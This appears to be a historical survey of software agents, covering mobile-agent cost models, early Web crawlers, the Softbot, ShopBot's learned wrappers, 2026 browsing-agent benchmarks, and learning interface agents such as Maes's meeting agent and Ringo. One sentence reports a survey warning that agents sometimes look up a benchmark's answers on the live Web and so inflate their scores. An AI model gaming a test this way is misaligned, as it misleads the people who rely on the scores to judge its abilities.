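When an agent needs several sources, it can move close to some of them and call the others remotely. Suppose a user on a slow wireless link needs to filter a large database and then send one short query to a second server. The agent should cross the slow link to reach the database, but it can query the second server from there. Moving again would send the whole agent over the network to save one short message.

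In *A Performance Model for Mobile Agent Systems*, Straßer and Schwehm modeled a typical mobile-computing task and found that the best plan mixed remote procedure calls with agent migrations. Measurements of real agents in Mole, a University of Stuttgart system, supported the model.

Finding the best mixture can be hard in itself. Iqbal, Baumann and Straßer (1998), in *Efficient Algorithms to Find Optimal Agent Migration Strategies*, gave a method for an agent that has to contact its sources in a fixed order. The cost of each step is the cost of moving the agent, which is zero if it stays where it is, plus that of calling the source from its new position. In one of their examples, the agent makes five contacts and can be at any of six locations for each, so there are 6⁵, or 7,776, possible plans. The method represents the choices as a network with one layer of six points for each contact.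 The lowest-cost plan is the shortest path through this network, which a computer can find by working backwards one layer at a time, without checking every plan.

This works only if the agent knows its contacts and all the relevant figures in advance, including the sizes of requests and replies and the speed of every connection. An agent exploring the Internet would rarely know these things. If it also has to choose the order of its contacts, the problem becomes NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time.

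Several agents may beat a central program for reasons other than their movement. *Distributed Retrieval of Management Information* reports experiments comparing agent designs for collecting data about the state of a network. In many situations, performance depended mainly on spreading the work over several agents and less on being close to the data. Mobility made the system more flexible but not faster.

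### How much faster networks changed

Kotz and colleagues' condition includes only the ratio of the two usable bandwidths, not the speed of the wireless channel. On a channel ten times as fast, with the same overheads, agents would save the same number of bits but less time.

For searches as small as the Dartmouth document search, faster networks removed most of the reason to send an agent. The agent reduced the data sent over the network by 165 kilobytes. At 14 kbps, a common speed among Web users in 1995, that would have saved about a minute and a half. At 100 Mbps it saved 13 milliseconds, less than the extra time the agent needed to search the documents. Faster interpreters would have reduced that extra time, and Gray and colleagues hoped to run agents nearly as quickly as compiled programs. But even an agent that ran as fast as C++ could have saved only a few milliseconds on this search.

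Faster networks helped less with delay. In Helin and colleagues' formula, an exchange takes the time needed to send the data at the network's speed, plus a fixed delay in each direction. More bandwidth shortens only the sending time. A program that makes hundreds of small calls in sequence, like the one in White's file-deletion example, still waits for each reply. A server can remove most of this waiting by accepting many requests in one message.

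Very large collections are the clearest exception. One terabyte takes about 22 hours to send at 100 Mbps and more than two hours at 1 Gbps, while a 6-kilobyte agent crosses either link in a fraction of a second. For Johansen's satellite archive, filtering the images where they were stored would still have made sense on a much faster network, as long as the archive's owner was willing to provide the computing.

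## How agents found and read information on the early Web

An agent had to find a data source and interpret its contents before it could filter the data there. On the early Web, the programs that made the most progress on both tasks stayed on their own computers and fetched pages.

### The crawler's loop

WebCrawler, which Brian Pinkerton built at the University of Washington, was one of the first crawlers to index the full text of pages and not just their titles. It started with a queue of known addresses and repeated four steps:

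1. Choose an address it has not visited yet.
2. Fetch the page and mark it as fetched.
3. Extract the page's links and add any new addresses to the queue.
4. Add the page's words to an index, which lists the pages that contain each word.

Pinkerton explained in *Finding What People Want* that he wanted WebCrawler's index to include at least one page from every server, because people could find their way around a single site more easily than between sites. Whenever a link led to a new server, WebCrawler fetched a page from there first. This also spread the load, so that even in a crawl of the whole Web, a server would get at most one request every few hours.

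A crawler spends most of its time waiting for servers to reply, so WebCrawler ran up to 15 fetching processes at once. On an ordinary PC, it indexed about 1,000 documents an hour. In 1994 its index covered nearly 50,000 documents on 9,000 servers, which would take about two days to index at that rate.

WebCrawler took an eighth of a second to search its finished index. It ranked the results by giving more weight to words that were frequent in a document but rare elsewhere. It usually found enough relevant pages but mixed them with many irrelevant ones, partly because the average query was only 1.5 words long.

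### One index or thousands of personal searchers

WebCrawler could also search the Web directly to answer one user's query. It looked up the query in its index, then followed unexplored links from the best matches, preferring links whose wording resembled the query. It added the new pages to the index and repeated the search until it had enough results or ran out of time. Pinkerton found this method fast and well targeted, but did not offer it to the public because of the load it would put on the network.

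A shared crawl can need fewer fetches than personal robots because many people use its results. Pinkerton imagined a crawl of 40,000 documents that serves 5,000 queries a day, with each query saving the user from opening three unnecessary pages. That saves 15,000 fetches a day, so in under three days the crawl would save more fetches than it used. (Pinkerton wrote "about eight days", which would be right if each query saved one page.) If each query instead sent out a personal robot that fetched 100 pages, the robots would make 500,000 fetches a day, enough for 12 complete crawls.

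Robots could overload the Web servers of the time. Koster (1995), in *Robots in the Web*, reported that when he tried 20 simultaneous retrievals from his own server, it became very slow within minutes. A visiting robot once crashed the server with 170 requests in a row. He compared using a personal robot to looking for a book by walking into every shop in the area instead of checking the Yellow Pages and visiting one or two bookshops.

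In *Ethical Web Agents*, Eichmann distinguished service agents, which build an index for everyone, from user agents, which work for one person. He wanted user agents to rely on service agents to search the Web as a whole. Reinier Post made the same point in *Re: Client Robot 'Ranjan'* about agents that would roam the Web with a profile of their owner's interests. If such profiles worked at all, he wrote, the best place to use them was on a global index. He thought personal robots were still useful for very recent information that no index included yet.

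MetaCrawler put this division of labour into practice by using existing indexes, so it did not have to crawl the Web itself. It sent a user's query to nine indexes at once, then merged and pruned the results (Etzioni, 1996).

### The Internet Softbot

The Internet Softbot was designed to carry out a user's request, whereas an index only gives the user a list of pages to read. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) uses the example "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University). The user fills in a form, and the Softbot translates it into a formal logical goal of delivering to Mitchell every file that is a memo about the budget and does not contain the word "draft".

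A planner then looks for actions that will achieve the goal. It has a library that describes what each Internet service or command requires and produces. For example, the directory service netfind requires a person's name and either their city or their institution, and produces a user ID and a machine name, which together make an email address.

Suppose the Softbot has to find the address of a researcher, David McAllester, but has no record of where he works. Finding his institution becomes a new goal. The Softbot searches bibliographic databases for a technical report by McAllester, which will name his institution. It then passes the institution to netfind and gets the address. Nobody has to program this sequence in advance, and if one service is down, the planner can look for another way.

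The Softbot often had to gather more information before it could complete its plan. Etzioni and Weld described a request for all of one researcher's reports that the user did not already have. The Softbot had to find the researcher's computer, list the reports there and check which ones were on the user's system before it could plan the downloads.

This task also requires the program to determine whether a list is complete. The Softbot may have a record of one Mitchell at CMU, but there could be others. The "finger" command returns every Mitchell there, so after running it the Softbot records that it has the full list. If there are several, it prompts the user to choose. If the user has not said where Mitchell works, a search could cover the whole Internet, so the Softbot requests more detail before it starts.

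Etzioni and Weld used the term local closed-world information for knowledge that a program treats as complete for one question but not for the world in general. After searching the airline reservation system SABRE, the Softbot could conclude that it had every fare between two cities. If it then received news of an extra flight, it dropped that conclusion and searched again.

The planning method was proven to find a plan if one existed, and the plan would achieve the goal, provided the descriptions of the services were correct. People had to write these descriptions by hand. Together with other background knowledge about the Internet, they made up about 30% of the Softbot's code. A plan could also do damage while achieving its goal, so Etzioni and Weld proposed separate safety rules. They gave examples of requests the Softbot had handled but no success rate. It rarely ran for more than a few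 days without a restart.

### Learning what a directory's answers mean

The Internet Learning Agent (ILA) was meant to replace some of the handwritten descriptions. In *Category Translation*, Perkowitz and Etzioni gave it information about people in their own department and had it look those people up in directories. When it sent the name "Etzioni" to the University of Washington's staff directory, the reply was "Oren Etzioni 685-3035 FR-35". ILA matched each item with a fact it already had. It could match FR-35 in two steps, going from Etzioni to his department and from the department to its mail stop.

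Etzioni's user ID was also "Etzioni", so this one example could not show whether the second item was a surname or a user ID. ILA looked for a person whose surname and user ID differed and queried the directory again. By the end of the test, the surname explanation had fitted 11 replies and contradicted none, while the user ID explanation had fitted eight and contradicted three. ILA chose the explanation with the fewest contradictions and used the number of successes only to break ties.

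Perkowitz and Etzioni calculated how many queries such a choice needs. Let G be the number of correct predictions that the better explanation makes in n queries, and B the number that its rival makes. If ILA chooses at random when they tie, its chance of picking the better one is

P = Σₓ P(G = x) × [P(B < x) + ½P(B = x)]

If the better of two explanations is right 95% of the time, the other is right half the time, and their errors are independent, then four random queries give a 94% chance of choosing the better one. A single query chosen to distinguish between them gives 90% confidence.

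ILA learned the staff directory in 16 queries. It then learned whois, an Internet-wide directory, and used it to find people at seven other universities whose directories it had not seen. Learning those directories took an average of 37 queries each. The results were mostly right but incomplete. At Rice University, where only two of 36 queries got a reply, ILA misidentified one item as a first name. It also could not learn a category it had no facts about, such as fax numbers. For each directory, the researchers had to supply a program that sent the queries and split the replies into separate items.

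### How ShopBot learned to use a store

Splitting up the reply is much harder when it is an ordinary web page, because headings, menus and advertisements surround the useful items. The usual solution was a wrapper, a procedure that extracts structured records, such as product and price, from the pages of one website. Programmers wrote wrappers by hand, which Etzioni argued could not keep up with the growth of the Web.

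*A Scalable Comparison-Shopping Agent for the World-Wide Web* (Doorenbos, Etzioni and Weld, 1997) presented ShopBot, which learned its own wrappers. It needed the address of a store's home page and a description of the product type, such as software. A person wrote the description once for each type, listing the product's attributes, some popular examples and the words that stores were likely to use on their search forms.

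ShopBot first follows links from the home page and collects the forms it finds. It discards any that ask for details such as a name, address and phone number, since these are unlikely to search the catalogue. In each remaining form, it decides what to type in each box by comparing the label next to it with a list of words, and leaves the box blank if nothing matches.

ShopBot then searches for several products that do not exist, with names such as "qrsabcdummynosuchprod", and saves the common pattern in the store's "not found" replies as a failure template. Next it searches for the popular products. Any reply that does not match the template counts as a success. If most of these searches fail, ShopBot rejects the form.

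The pages returned by successful searches usually begin and end with the same material, such as the store's logo and menus. ShopBot replaces the details of each product with placeholders, finds the longest matching beginning and ending, and removes both, leaving a section that contains the product listings.

The researchers identified product listings by their layout, because each online store lists all its products in the same format and starts each listing on a new line. They had expected listings to be easy to spot by the product's name or a price, but the name also appeared in messages such as "Your search for Encarta matched 3 items", and some stores showed the price only on another page.

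ShopBot therefore cuts the page into lines wherever an HTML tag, one of the codes that control a page's layout, starts a new one. It then reduces each line to its tags and replaces the wording between them with the word "text". Doorenbos and colleagues gave this example, here without the address in the link:

`<li>Click<a href="...">here</a>for the price of Encarta.`

The `<li>` tag starts an item in a list, and the `<a>` and `</a>` tags mark the beginning and end of a link. ShopBot removes the link's address and replaces "Click", "here" and "for the price of Encarta." to get

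`<li>text<a>text</a>text`

A line about another product in the same layout would produce exactly the same format, even though its wording and link were different.

To choose between formats, ShopBot adds up three counts for each: the lines that contain any text, those that contain a price, and those that contain at least one required attribute of the product, such as its name. Suppose the test searches return 30 product lines in one format. All 30 contain text and a product name, and 28 contain a price, so the format scores 30 + 28 + 30 = 88. Forty lines of links to other departments, with no prices or product details, score only 40. ShopBot chooses the format with the highest score and gives the same score to the search form that produced that format.

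ShopBot kept the best search form for each store and saved a description of how to use it, called a wrapper. The wrapper recorded the form's address, how to fill it in, what a failed search looked like, which text to remove from the beginning and end of a results page, and how products were listed. Learning a store took five to 15 minutes. When a customer later asked for a product, ShopBot searched all the stores at once, used the wrappers to pick out the listings and sorted them by price.

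### What the tests showed

Doorenbos and colleagues asked seven people who had used a web browser but were new to online shopping to find the best prices for four programs. Three people used ShopBot, two used the Netscape browser's search tools, and two had those tools plus the addresses of the 12 stores that ShopBot searched.

| | ShopBot | Search tools and list of stores | Search tools alone |
|---|---|---|---|
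| People | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean time (minutes:seconds) | 13:20 | 112:30 | 58:30 |
| Netscape Navigator | $30.71 | $38.21 | $40.95 |
| Hummingbird eXceed | $373.06 | Not found | $610.00 |
| Microsoft Word | $282.71 | $282.71 | $294.97 |
| Intuit Quicken | $42.95 | $41.50 | $42.95 |

ShopBot's users were more than four times as fast as those who had only search tools. They also got the best average price, or tied for it, on every program except Quicken, which someone in the group with the list found for less at a store ShopBot did not cover.

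The test showed that novices could use ShopBot and finish quickly, but it was too small to measure how much time ShopBot would save people in general. The researchers published only averages. Even if all three ShopBot users finished before the other four people, that would happen by chance one time in 35. The evidence that a list of stores slowed people down is weaker still. With two people in each group, both people given the list would be slower than both people in the other group one time in six by chance.

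The times also exclude learning. At five to 15 minutes per store, learning 12 stores would have taken one to three hours. ShopBot had to learn each store only once for all its users, so it had the same advantage as a central index.

In another test, the researchers asked someone unfamiliar with ShopBot to find software stores with a search function. The person found ten, and ShopBot could shop at all of them. But the researchers had already studied four of these stores while designing the program, and ShopBot needed help at one store where the only route to the search form was through a picture. It therefore learned at least five new stores without help. At some stores, however, it found a product but could not work out its price.

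The method also worked for a second type of product, music CDs. The researchers spent a day writing a description of CDs, and ShopBot then worked at four CD stores. BargainFinder, an earlier agent with handwritten code for each store, worked at three of the eight stores it tried. Three others blocked it, and it found nothing at the remaining two, perhaps because its code was out of date.

### Where wrappers broke

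ShopBot's scoring rule failed when a page had too many non-product lines of one kind. If the store in the example above had 100 department links among its results instead of 40, the links would score 100, more than the products' 88. ShopBot also relied on each product listing fitting on one line. Doorenbos and colleagues knew of several stores whose formats it could not learn for reasons like these.

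Even a correct wrapper extracted text without interpreting it. ShopBot could not distinguish a program from an upgrade to it, so the cheaper upgrades appeared at the top of the list. Nor could it recognize that a price of $1 for the Encarta encyclopedia was probably a mistake. It also could not search stores that had no search form or that showed their products only in pictures or Java programs.

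A store could also break a wrapper by changing its page design, and ShopBot then had to learn the store again. *A prototype agent to assist shoppers*, by Inder, Hurst and Kato, describes the same problem with Maxwell, an agent that compared bookshops using handwritten templates. The shops often changed their sites without notice, and the researchers could never be sure they had covered every page format a shop used.

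A University of Washington project led by Nick Kushmerick, with Weld and Doorenbos, identified a class of wrappers that a program could learn efficiently and that worked for 48% of a sample of Internet sources. Pages of ordinary prose needed another approach. In *Learning to Extract Text-based Information from the World Wide Web* (1997), Soderland pointed out that existing language programs expected full sentences and did badly on the fragments common on web pages. His program used the page layout to divide the text into sensible pieces before interpreting it.

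Shopping agents became a commercial service. In October 1997 the search company Excite bought Netbot, which made a shopping agent called Jango. Tweney (1997) reported in *Shopping agents help consumers find the best deals* that Excite had moved Jango to its own servers, where anyone with a browser could use it to compare prices for CDs, books, computers and travel.

### Reading unfamiliar sites in 2026

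Today's language-model agents do not need a wrapper for each site. The model can usually tell from the words on a page which number is the price and whether the product is an upgrade, even on an unfamiliar site. But it has to interpret each new page, whereas ShopBot only had to match a saved pattern.

These agents still depend on central indexes. *LifeSearch* (2026), which tested 12 agents on 203 research tasks, gave each agent a search tool, a page-fetching tool and the ability to run code. The agent chooses a query, reads some of the results and uses what it learns to choose the next step, much as the Softbot alternated between planning and gathering information. An agent can also operate a browser to use sites that require clicking and typing.

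*WebMall* (2025) sets tasks that closely resemble ShopBot's. Agents must compare products across four shops and, in some tasks, also place an order. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) uses the same shops, with 4,421 offers and 91 tasks, to compare agents that read ordinary pages with agents that get data in other ways, including through interfaces designed for programs. Doorenbos and colleagues hoped in 1997 that customers would eventually demand such interfaces, and the Semantic Web had a similar aim.

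BrowseComp, a common test of finding information, has 1,266 questions that a single search should not be able to answer. Steel, which tracks published results, listed a top score of 92.2% in July 2026, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. That system used several agents together, and LLM Reference gives 90.4% for the single-agent version. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 improved more with several agents, from 84.3% to 88.5%, according to Steel's *BrowseComp* page. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement as the state of the art in browsing.

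The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that agents can sometimes find a benchmark's answers on the live Web instead of working them out from scattered evidence, which inflates their scores. Scores also depend on the search engine, and OpenRouter measures this effect by running *BrowseComp* with the same model and different search tools.

Tasks that require an agent to operate a site are harder. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) gives success rates of 66% to 72% for several models on the 812 tasks of WebArena-Verified, though these were not the strongest models. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), Claude's browser agent completed the exploration stage of 98.9% of shopping tasks but finished only 82.8% of them, so finding the right product was seldom the problem on those sites.

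### The errors that remain

*Explore Before Committing* (2026) traced each failed attempt to the first mistake the agent could not recover from. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult research questions, about 78% of failures began before the agent had found a reliable direction for its search. On GAIA, a test of more general tasks, only about 6% did, and more of the failures came when the agent put its answer together.

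Some sites also block agents, as the CD stores did with BargainFinder. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) examined 4,666 steps that agents took on BrowseComp and found errors in 1,162 of them. Measures to block bots caused 392 of these errors, about a third, and choosing the wrong tool caused another 434.

Graphics are less of an obstacle than they were for ShopBot, but agents still have trouble with some of them. *WebFovea* (2026) tested an agent that works from images of the page on 100 tasks on live websites. It answered about 55 correctly, counting the best result from several runs. Crowded charts and controls drawn as a single image caused some of the failures. However, the agent was responsible for only a minority of the failures, because in 13 tasks the official answer was out of date or used a different definition, and in 16 the researchers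 could not reach the site from their network.

Language also affects how well agents perform. *LoWAgent* (2026) compared agents on six websites in five languages. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, completed 86.4% of tasks in English and 79.1% in Amharic. Llama 3.1 8B, an older open model, dropped much more, from 40.9% to 6.4%.

Agents can also decide too early that something does not exist. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) describes a task that required publishing a page titled "my summer vacation". Claude Opus 5.5 concluded that the page did not exist and stopped, although other agents found and published it. The Softbot's designers had tried to prevent such mistakes by letting it treat a list as complete only when the source was known to return everything. A language-model agent has no such formal rule unless its developers add one.

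Even when the evidence is available, an agent may not make good use of it. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested six leading models on questions with the evidence either clearly presented or buried. Burying it reduced the accuracy of Anthropic's Fable 5 from 89.4% to 77.9% and that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 85.2% to 67.5%. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell the least, from 82.9% to 78.9%.

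Extracting a passage from a page, as wrappers did, is now one of the more reliable steps in an agent's work. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) checked the parts of a research system called AI-Q separately. The part that copied relevant snippets made mistakes in 3.8% of the cases checked, while the part that combined findings into new text made mistakes in 70.8%. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers checked whole runs for the snippets and single sentences for the combined text. The system also used weaker models for some parts than for others, and a stronger model might have combined the findings more accurately.

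## How agents learned what their users wanted

An agent that can find and read information still needs to know what its user would want. In the early 1990s, either users or programmers normally supplied this knowledge. Maes and Kozierok criticized both methods in *Learning Interface Agents* (1993). Users of the Oval system had to notice when a rule for sorting mail would help, write it in a formal language and revise it when their habits changed. UCEgo, which gave advice about Unix, depended on a large body of knowledge that programmers had entered by hand. Little of that work carried over to other applications, and the program could not adapt to one person's habits.

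Maes and Kozierok, at MIT, built agents that started with very little knowledge and learned by watching the user work. They expected this to succeed only if users often repeated the same actions and worked differently from one another. Without repetition, an agent would have no pattern to learn, and if everyone handled mail the same way, a programmer could write the rules once.

### From past cases to a decision

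One agent handled email and another handled meetings. Whenever the user did something, the agent stored the action with a description of the situation. In *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (1992), Kozierok and Maes described each situation with 32 hand-picked details, or features, covering the meeting itself, any conflicting meetings and the user's schedule for that day and week.

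When a new invitation arrives, the agent calculates the distance between it and each stored one by adding up the differences between their features. It gives more weight to features that have correlated with a particular response in the past. It also learns which values are alike. If the user tends to give two colleagues the same answer, the agent treats their names as close together.

The agent then takes the N closest cases (five in the tests) and gives each possible action a score:

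score = Σ 1/d

The sum covers the cases in which the user took that action, and d is the distance to each. The agent predicts the action with the highest score and calculates its confidence:

confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) / (d₂/n₂)) × (n₁ + n₂)/N

Here d₁ is the distance to the closest case with the predicted action, and n₁ is the number of such cases within a fixed maximum distance. d₂ and n₂ are the same quantities for cases with any other action. A negative result counts as zero.

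The user sets two confidence thresholds, "tell-me" and the higher "do-it". When the agent's confidence in an action is below the tell-me threshold, it stays silent. Between the two thresholds, it suggests the action. Above the do-it threshold, it acts without asking and lists what it did in a report. Each type of action can have its own thresholds, so a user can require more confidence for actions that are hard to undo.

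The table shows three invented invitations, with a tell-me threshold of 0.4 and a do-it threshold of 0.8.

| Invitation | Distances to similar invitations the user accepted | Distances to those the user declined | Scores (accept, decline) | Confidence in "accept" | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early on, with only two stored cases | 6 | 10 | 0.17, 0.10 | 0.16 | Nothing |
| Later, with mixed evidence | 4, 8, 8, 8 | 2 | 0.63, 0.50 | 0.50 | Suggests accepting |
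| Later, with clear evidence | 2, 4, 5, 10 | 5 | 1.05, 0.20 | 0.90 | Accepts |

The confidence formula measures how strongly the stored cases agree, so a confidence of 0.90 does not mean that the agent is right nine times in ten. Users can learn how often such predictions are correct only from experience. Kozierok and Maes planned to help users choose their thresholds by showing them a graph of the agent's past predictions, right and wrong.

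The agent could also learn from corrections. After a wrong prediction, it asked the user whether it had misjudged the importance of a person or topic. If the user accepted a meeting that the agent had predicted they would decline, and gave the organizer as the reason, the organizer's rating went up. Users could teach the mail agent directly by making up a message with only the sender filled in and dragging it to a folder. Because the agent stored individual cases, it could explain a suggestion by pointing to similar past situations.

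### A test with imaginary colleagues

Kozierok and Maes tested the meeting agents on several months of invented invitations. They made up a research group of a professor, her director and six students, mostly based on real people, and decided how each would respond. The seven agents whose results they plotted all eventually made mostly correct predictions, and almost all the wrong ones had low confidence.

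The agents also arranged two meetings of the whole group. Each agent rated the available times by predicting how its user would respond to an invitation. The agent calling the meeting then added up the ratings, giving more weight to people whom the others considered important. Everyone could accept both times, though the second was less convenient for two people. A manual check found no better time.

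This test showed that the method could learn regular habits from a few dozen examples, but not whether people would find the agents useful, because the users were hypothetical. Maes and Kozierok expected real users to be less consistent and their agents to take longer to learn. Still, in a 1995 Wired interview preserved in Elon University's archive, Maes said she suspected that the mail agent would become a product within two years.

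### Learning from the words on a page

A mail agent sees the same senders repeatedly, but a Web user constantly opens new pages. Several agents therefore used content-based filtering, in which they learned which words appeared on pages that interested the user and looked for those words on other pages.

Pazzani, Muramatsu and Billsus, in *Syskill & Webert*, describe an agent from the University of California, Irvine, that asked users to rate pages as hot, lukewarm or cold. It kept a separate profile for each topic, since words that mark a good page about biology say little about a good page about films. To build a profile, it first chose the 128 words that best separated hot pages from the rest. It measured this by information gain, the amount by which knowing whether word W is on a page reduces uncertainty about the rating:

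E(W, S) = I(S) − [P(W present) × I(S with W) + P(W absent) × I(S without W)]

S is the set of rated pages, and I(S) is its uncertainty in bits, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of pages in each class. Suppose a user has rated 20 pages, half of them hot, so I(S) is 1 bit. A word that appears on five hot pages and no others has a gain of about 0.31 bits, while a word that appears on half of each group has a gain of zero.

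The agent then used a naive Bayesian classifier to estimate the probability that the user would like a new page. The classifier starts with the overall share of hot pages and adjusts it for each word, based on how often that word appeared on hot pages and on other pages. It is called "naive" because it treats words as independent, even though words such as "machine" and "learning" often appear together.

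Four people rated pages to create six profiles, each with 26 to 154 pages. After training on 20 pages, the classifier correctly classified 77.1% of the remaining pages on average. Of the other methods tested, a nearest-neighbor method and a neural network each reached 75.0%, and a decision-tree program reached 70.6%.

The classifier was much more accurate when it assigned very high or very low probabilities. In a separate test on 127 biomedical pages, it gave 21 pages a probability above 0.9 of being liked, and the user had liked 19 of them. It gave 64 a probability below 0.1, and the user had liked only one. About a third of the pages fell in between. But the test covered one person's profile on one topic, and for each prediction the classifier learned from all the other rated pages, far more than the 20 that Pazzani and colleagues thought most users would be willing to rate.

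Syskill & Webert could also turn a profile into a 14-word query for the Lycos search service and filter the results. It had to download each page to rate it, which was slow on the connections of the time. When it used only the first 2,048 characters of each page, average accuracy fell slightly, from 76.3% to 74.2%.

### Learning from clicks

Rating pages takes effort, so other agents learned from ordinary browsing. *WebWatcher* (Armstrong, Freitag and colleagues, 1995) describes an agent at Carnegie Mellon University that first asked what the user was looking for. It then sent back each page with the most promising links highlighted and recorded which link the user chose.

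One of the methods they tried, TFIDF, favors frequent but distinctive words, as WebCrawler's ranking did:

weight = f × (log₂ n − log₂ D)

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the text, n is the number of texts and D is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,024 texts, a word found in 16 of them gets a weight of 6 for each appearance, while a word found in all of them gets zero. Each text becomes a list of such weights, and the similarity between lists a and b is their cosine:

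cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The similarity between two lists of weighted words is 1 if their weights are in the same proportions and 0 if they have no weighted words in common. To score a new link, WebWatcher measured how similar the words in and around it were to those of links that users had followed, then subtracted their similarity to those of links that users had passed over.

Armstrong and colleagues collected 30 searches for technical papers by three users, all starting from the same page. They trained each learning method on 29 searches, tested it on the remaining one and repeated this for all 30. Winnow, which learned a weight for the presence or absence of each word, ranked the user's chosen link first in 30% of cases and in the top three in 54%. Picking links at random would have found the chosen link 6% of the time, since the average page had 16 links. When Winnow gave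 advice only in the 10% of cases where it was most confident, its top-ranked link was the one the user chose 53% of the time.

These figures measure how well WebWatcher predicted clicks. A clicked link may not lead to the user's goal, and seven of the 30 searches failed to find a paper. Armstrong and colleagues had wanted to predict which link led to the goal by the shortest route, but data on clicks was easier to collect.

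Letizia, which Henry Lieberman built at MIT, used TFIDF to build a profile from the pages the user visited, without asking for a goal (Lieberman 1997, *Autonomous Interface Agents*). While the user read a page, Letizia searched the pages one link away, then those two links away, and displayed the most promising ones in a separate window. If someone who often read about France and about jazz opened a calendar of events in Boston, Letizia could find a French jazz festival a couple of links away.

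Lieberman admitted that TFIDF was "not very reliable" but argued that Letizia's mistakes were acceptable because users could ignore its window and it would try again on the next page.

### Learning from people with similar taste

Word-based methods could not judge music or tell a well-written article from a bad one that used the same words. One user in the Syskill & Webert test rated bands after listening to their songs, but the program could learn only from the text of the bands' pages.

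Shardanand and Maes (1995), in *Social Information Filtering*, avoided this problem with Ringo, which recommended music by comparing people's ratings. This approach is now usually called collaborative filtering. New users received a list of 125 artists by email and rated those they knew from 1 ("Pass the earplugs") to 7 ("Can't live without it"). Ringo then measured how closely each pair of users agreed:

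r = Σ(x − 4)(y − 4) / √(Σ(x − 4)² × Σ(y − 4)²)

Here x and y are the two users' ratings of the same artist. The formula subtracts 4, the neutral rating, from each rating, so a pair of ratings increases r only when both users like the artist or both dislike it. Suppose Ann rates three artists 7, 1 and 3, and Ben rates them 6, 2 and 5. Then r is 11/√(19 × 9), or about 0.84.

To predict Ann's rating of a new artist, Ringo averages the ratings of users whose r with Ann is above a threshold, weighting each rating by r. If Ben, with an r of 0.84, gave the artist a 6 and another user, with an r of 0.7, gave it a 4, the prediction is (0.84 × 6 + 0.7 × 4)/1.54, or about 5.1.

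Shardanand and Maes tested several methods on the profiles of 1,000 real users. They hid 20% of each person's ratings and predicted them from the rest. For comparison, they predicted every rating from the artist's average rating.

| Method | Average error, all ratings | Average error, ratings of 1–2 or 6–7 | Share of ratings it could predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The artist's average | 1.3 | 1.8 | 90% |
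| Standard correlation, all users | 1.1 | 1.5 | 99% |
| Ringo's formula, r above 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 91% |
| Similar artists instead of similar users, r above 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 65% |

Across all ratings, Ringo's formula predicted only slightly better than each artist's average rating did, because most of those averages were near 4 and so were many individual ratings. Its advantage was much larger for strong likes and dislikes, which matter most in a recommendation. The hidden ratings were all for artists the users already knew, so the test did not measure whether people enjoyed the unfamiliar music Ringo suggested.

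The recommendation system Ringo opened in July 1994 and had 2,100 users by September. In its first weeks, people wrote to complain about bad recommendations. As more joined, some began to call it "unnervingly accurate", though many new users still had to correct a round or two of poor suggestions first. *GroupLens* describes a similar system for Usenet discussion groups, in which readers could rate articles under pseudonyms without making the predictions worse. Ringo later became a commercial service called Firefly, which Microsoft bought in 1998.

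### The case for direct control

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland thought designers should give people better controls instead of agents. He favored direct manipulation, in which users point at or drag objects on the screen and can immediately see and reverse the result. Shneiderman and Maes (1997) published excerpts from their debates at two conferences that year. ACM (1997), the computing society that ran one of the conferences, summarized the case for direct manipulation in a press release. The argument was that the technique had solved difficult interface problems for two decades and could still improve, and that most people wanted control and a sense of accomplishment, which agents working on their own would not give them.

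Maes had already accepted part of this argument. In 1993 she and Kozierok wrote that Shneiderman had "convincingly argued" that users given a highly capable agent from the start would feel a loss of control. Maes and Kozierok's agents therefore did almost nothing at first, and users could hand over tasks as they came to trust them. The agents also supplemented the ordinary direct-manipulation interfaces of the calendar and mail programs.

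Some tasks bring no sense of accomplishment. In an interview with Edge, Maes gave the example of repeatedly checking how much milk was in the fridge. Lieberman added that software was gaining functions too fast for each to have its own command.

The two thresholds only partly answer Shneiderman's objection. They let the user decide how much confidence an agent needs before it acts, but the agent calculates that confidence from features that somebody chose in advance. Suppose an invitation looks just like 20 that the user accepted, except that it comes the day after a family bereavement. If no feature records the bereavement, the agent will accept the invitation with high confidence.

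Suggestions have a drawback too, because they interrupt people. Schiaffino (2006) noted that Microsoft had dropped Clippit, the animated assistant in its Office software, after widespread scorn from developers. As an alternative to the confidence method, Schiaffino proposed that the agent learn in which situations a user would accept an interruption.

### Lanier's objection

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, argued in his 1995 essay *Agents of Alienation* that people who believe a program is intelligent will lower their own standards to make it seem so. He worried that if an agent had a crude picture of someone's interests, that person might settle for what it offered and come to resemble the picture. Advertisers would then try to influence the agent instead of the person.

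If Lanier was right, counting how many suggestions users accept would be a misleading test of an agent, because the count rises whether the suggestions improve or the users become less demanding. Kozierok and Maes's test avoided this problem because they fixed the imaginary users' responses in advance. Ringo's test used ratings people had already given, so it was less exposed to the problem than such a count. But neither test could show whether people's tastes narrowed after months of using an agent, which was Lanier's main concern.

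### What the agents could not learn

"Self-teaching" in these systems meant adjusting numbers within a framework that people had built. The meeting agent could learn that its user declined early meetings, but it could predict only actions the user had already taken in similar situations, so it could not discover a better way to run a calendar. It also could not add to its list of 32 features, though Kozierok and Maes suggested that users might one day write new ones in the programming language Lisp.

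The agents also had little relevant data when a user had a new goal. WebWatcher had learned only from searches for technical papers, and Syskill & Webert needed fresh ratings for each new topic. Ringo could recommend artists a user had never heard of, but only if other users had rated those artists. When a student's timetable changed at the start of a term, the meeting agent's old cases became misleading. It discarded the oldest cases when its memory was full, but it could not detect that the user's circumstances had changed.

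Some agents learned about their sources instead of their users. ShopBot, for example, learned the layout of online shops. None of these personal agents did both.

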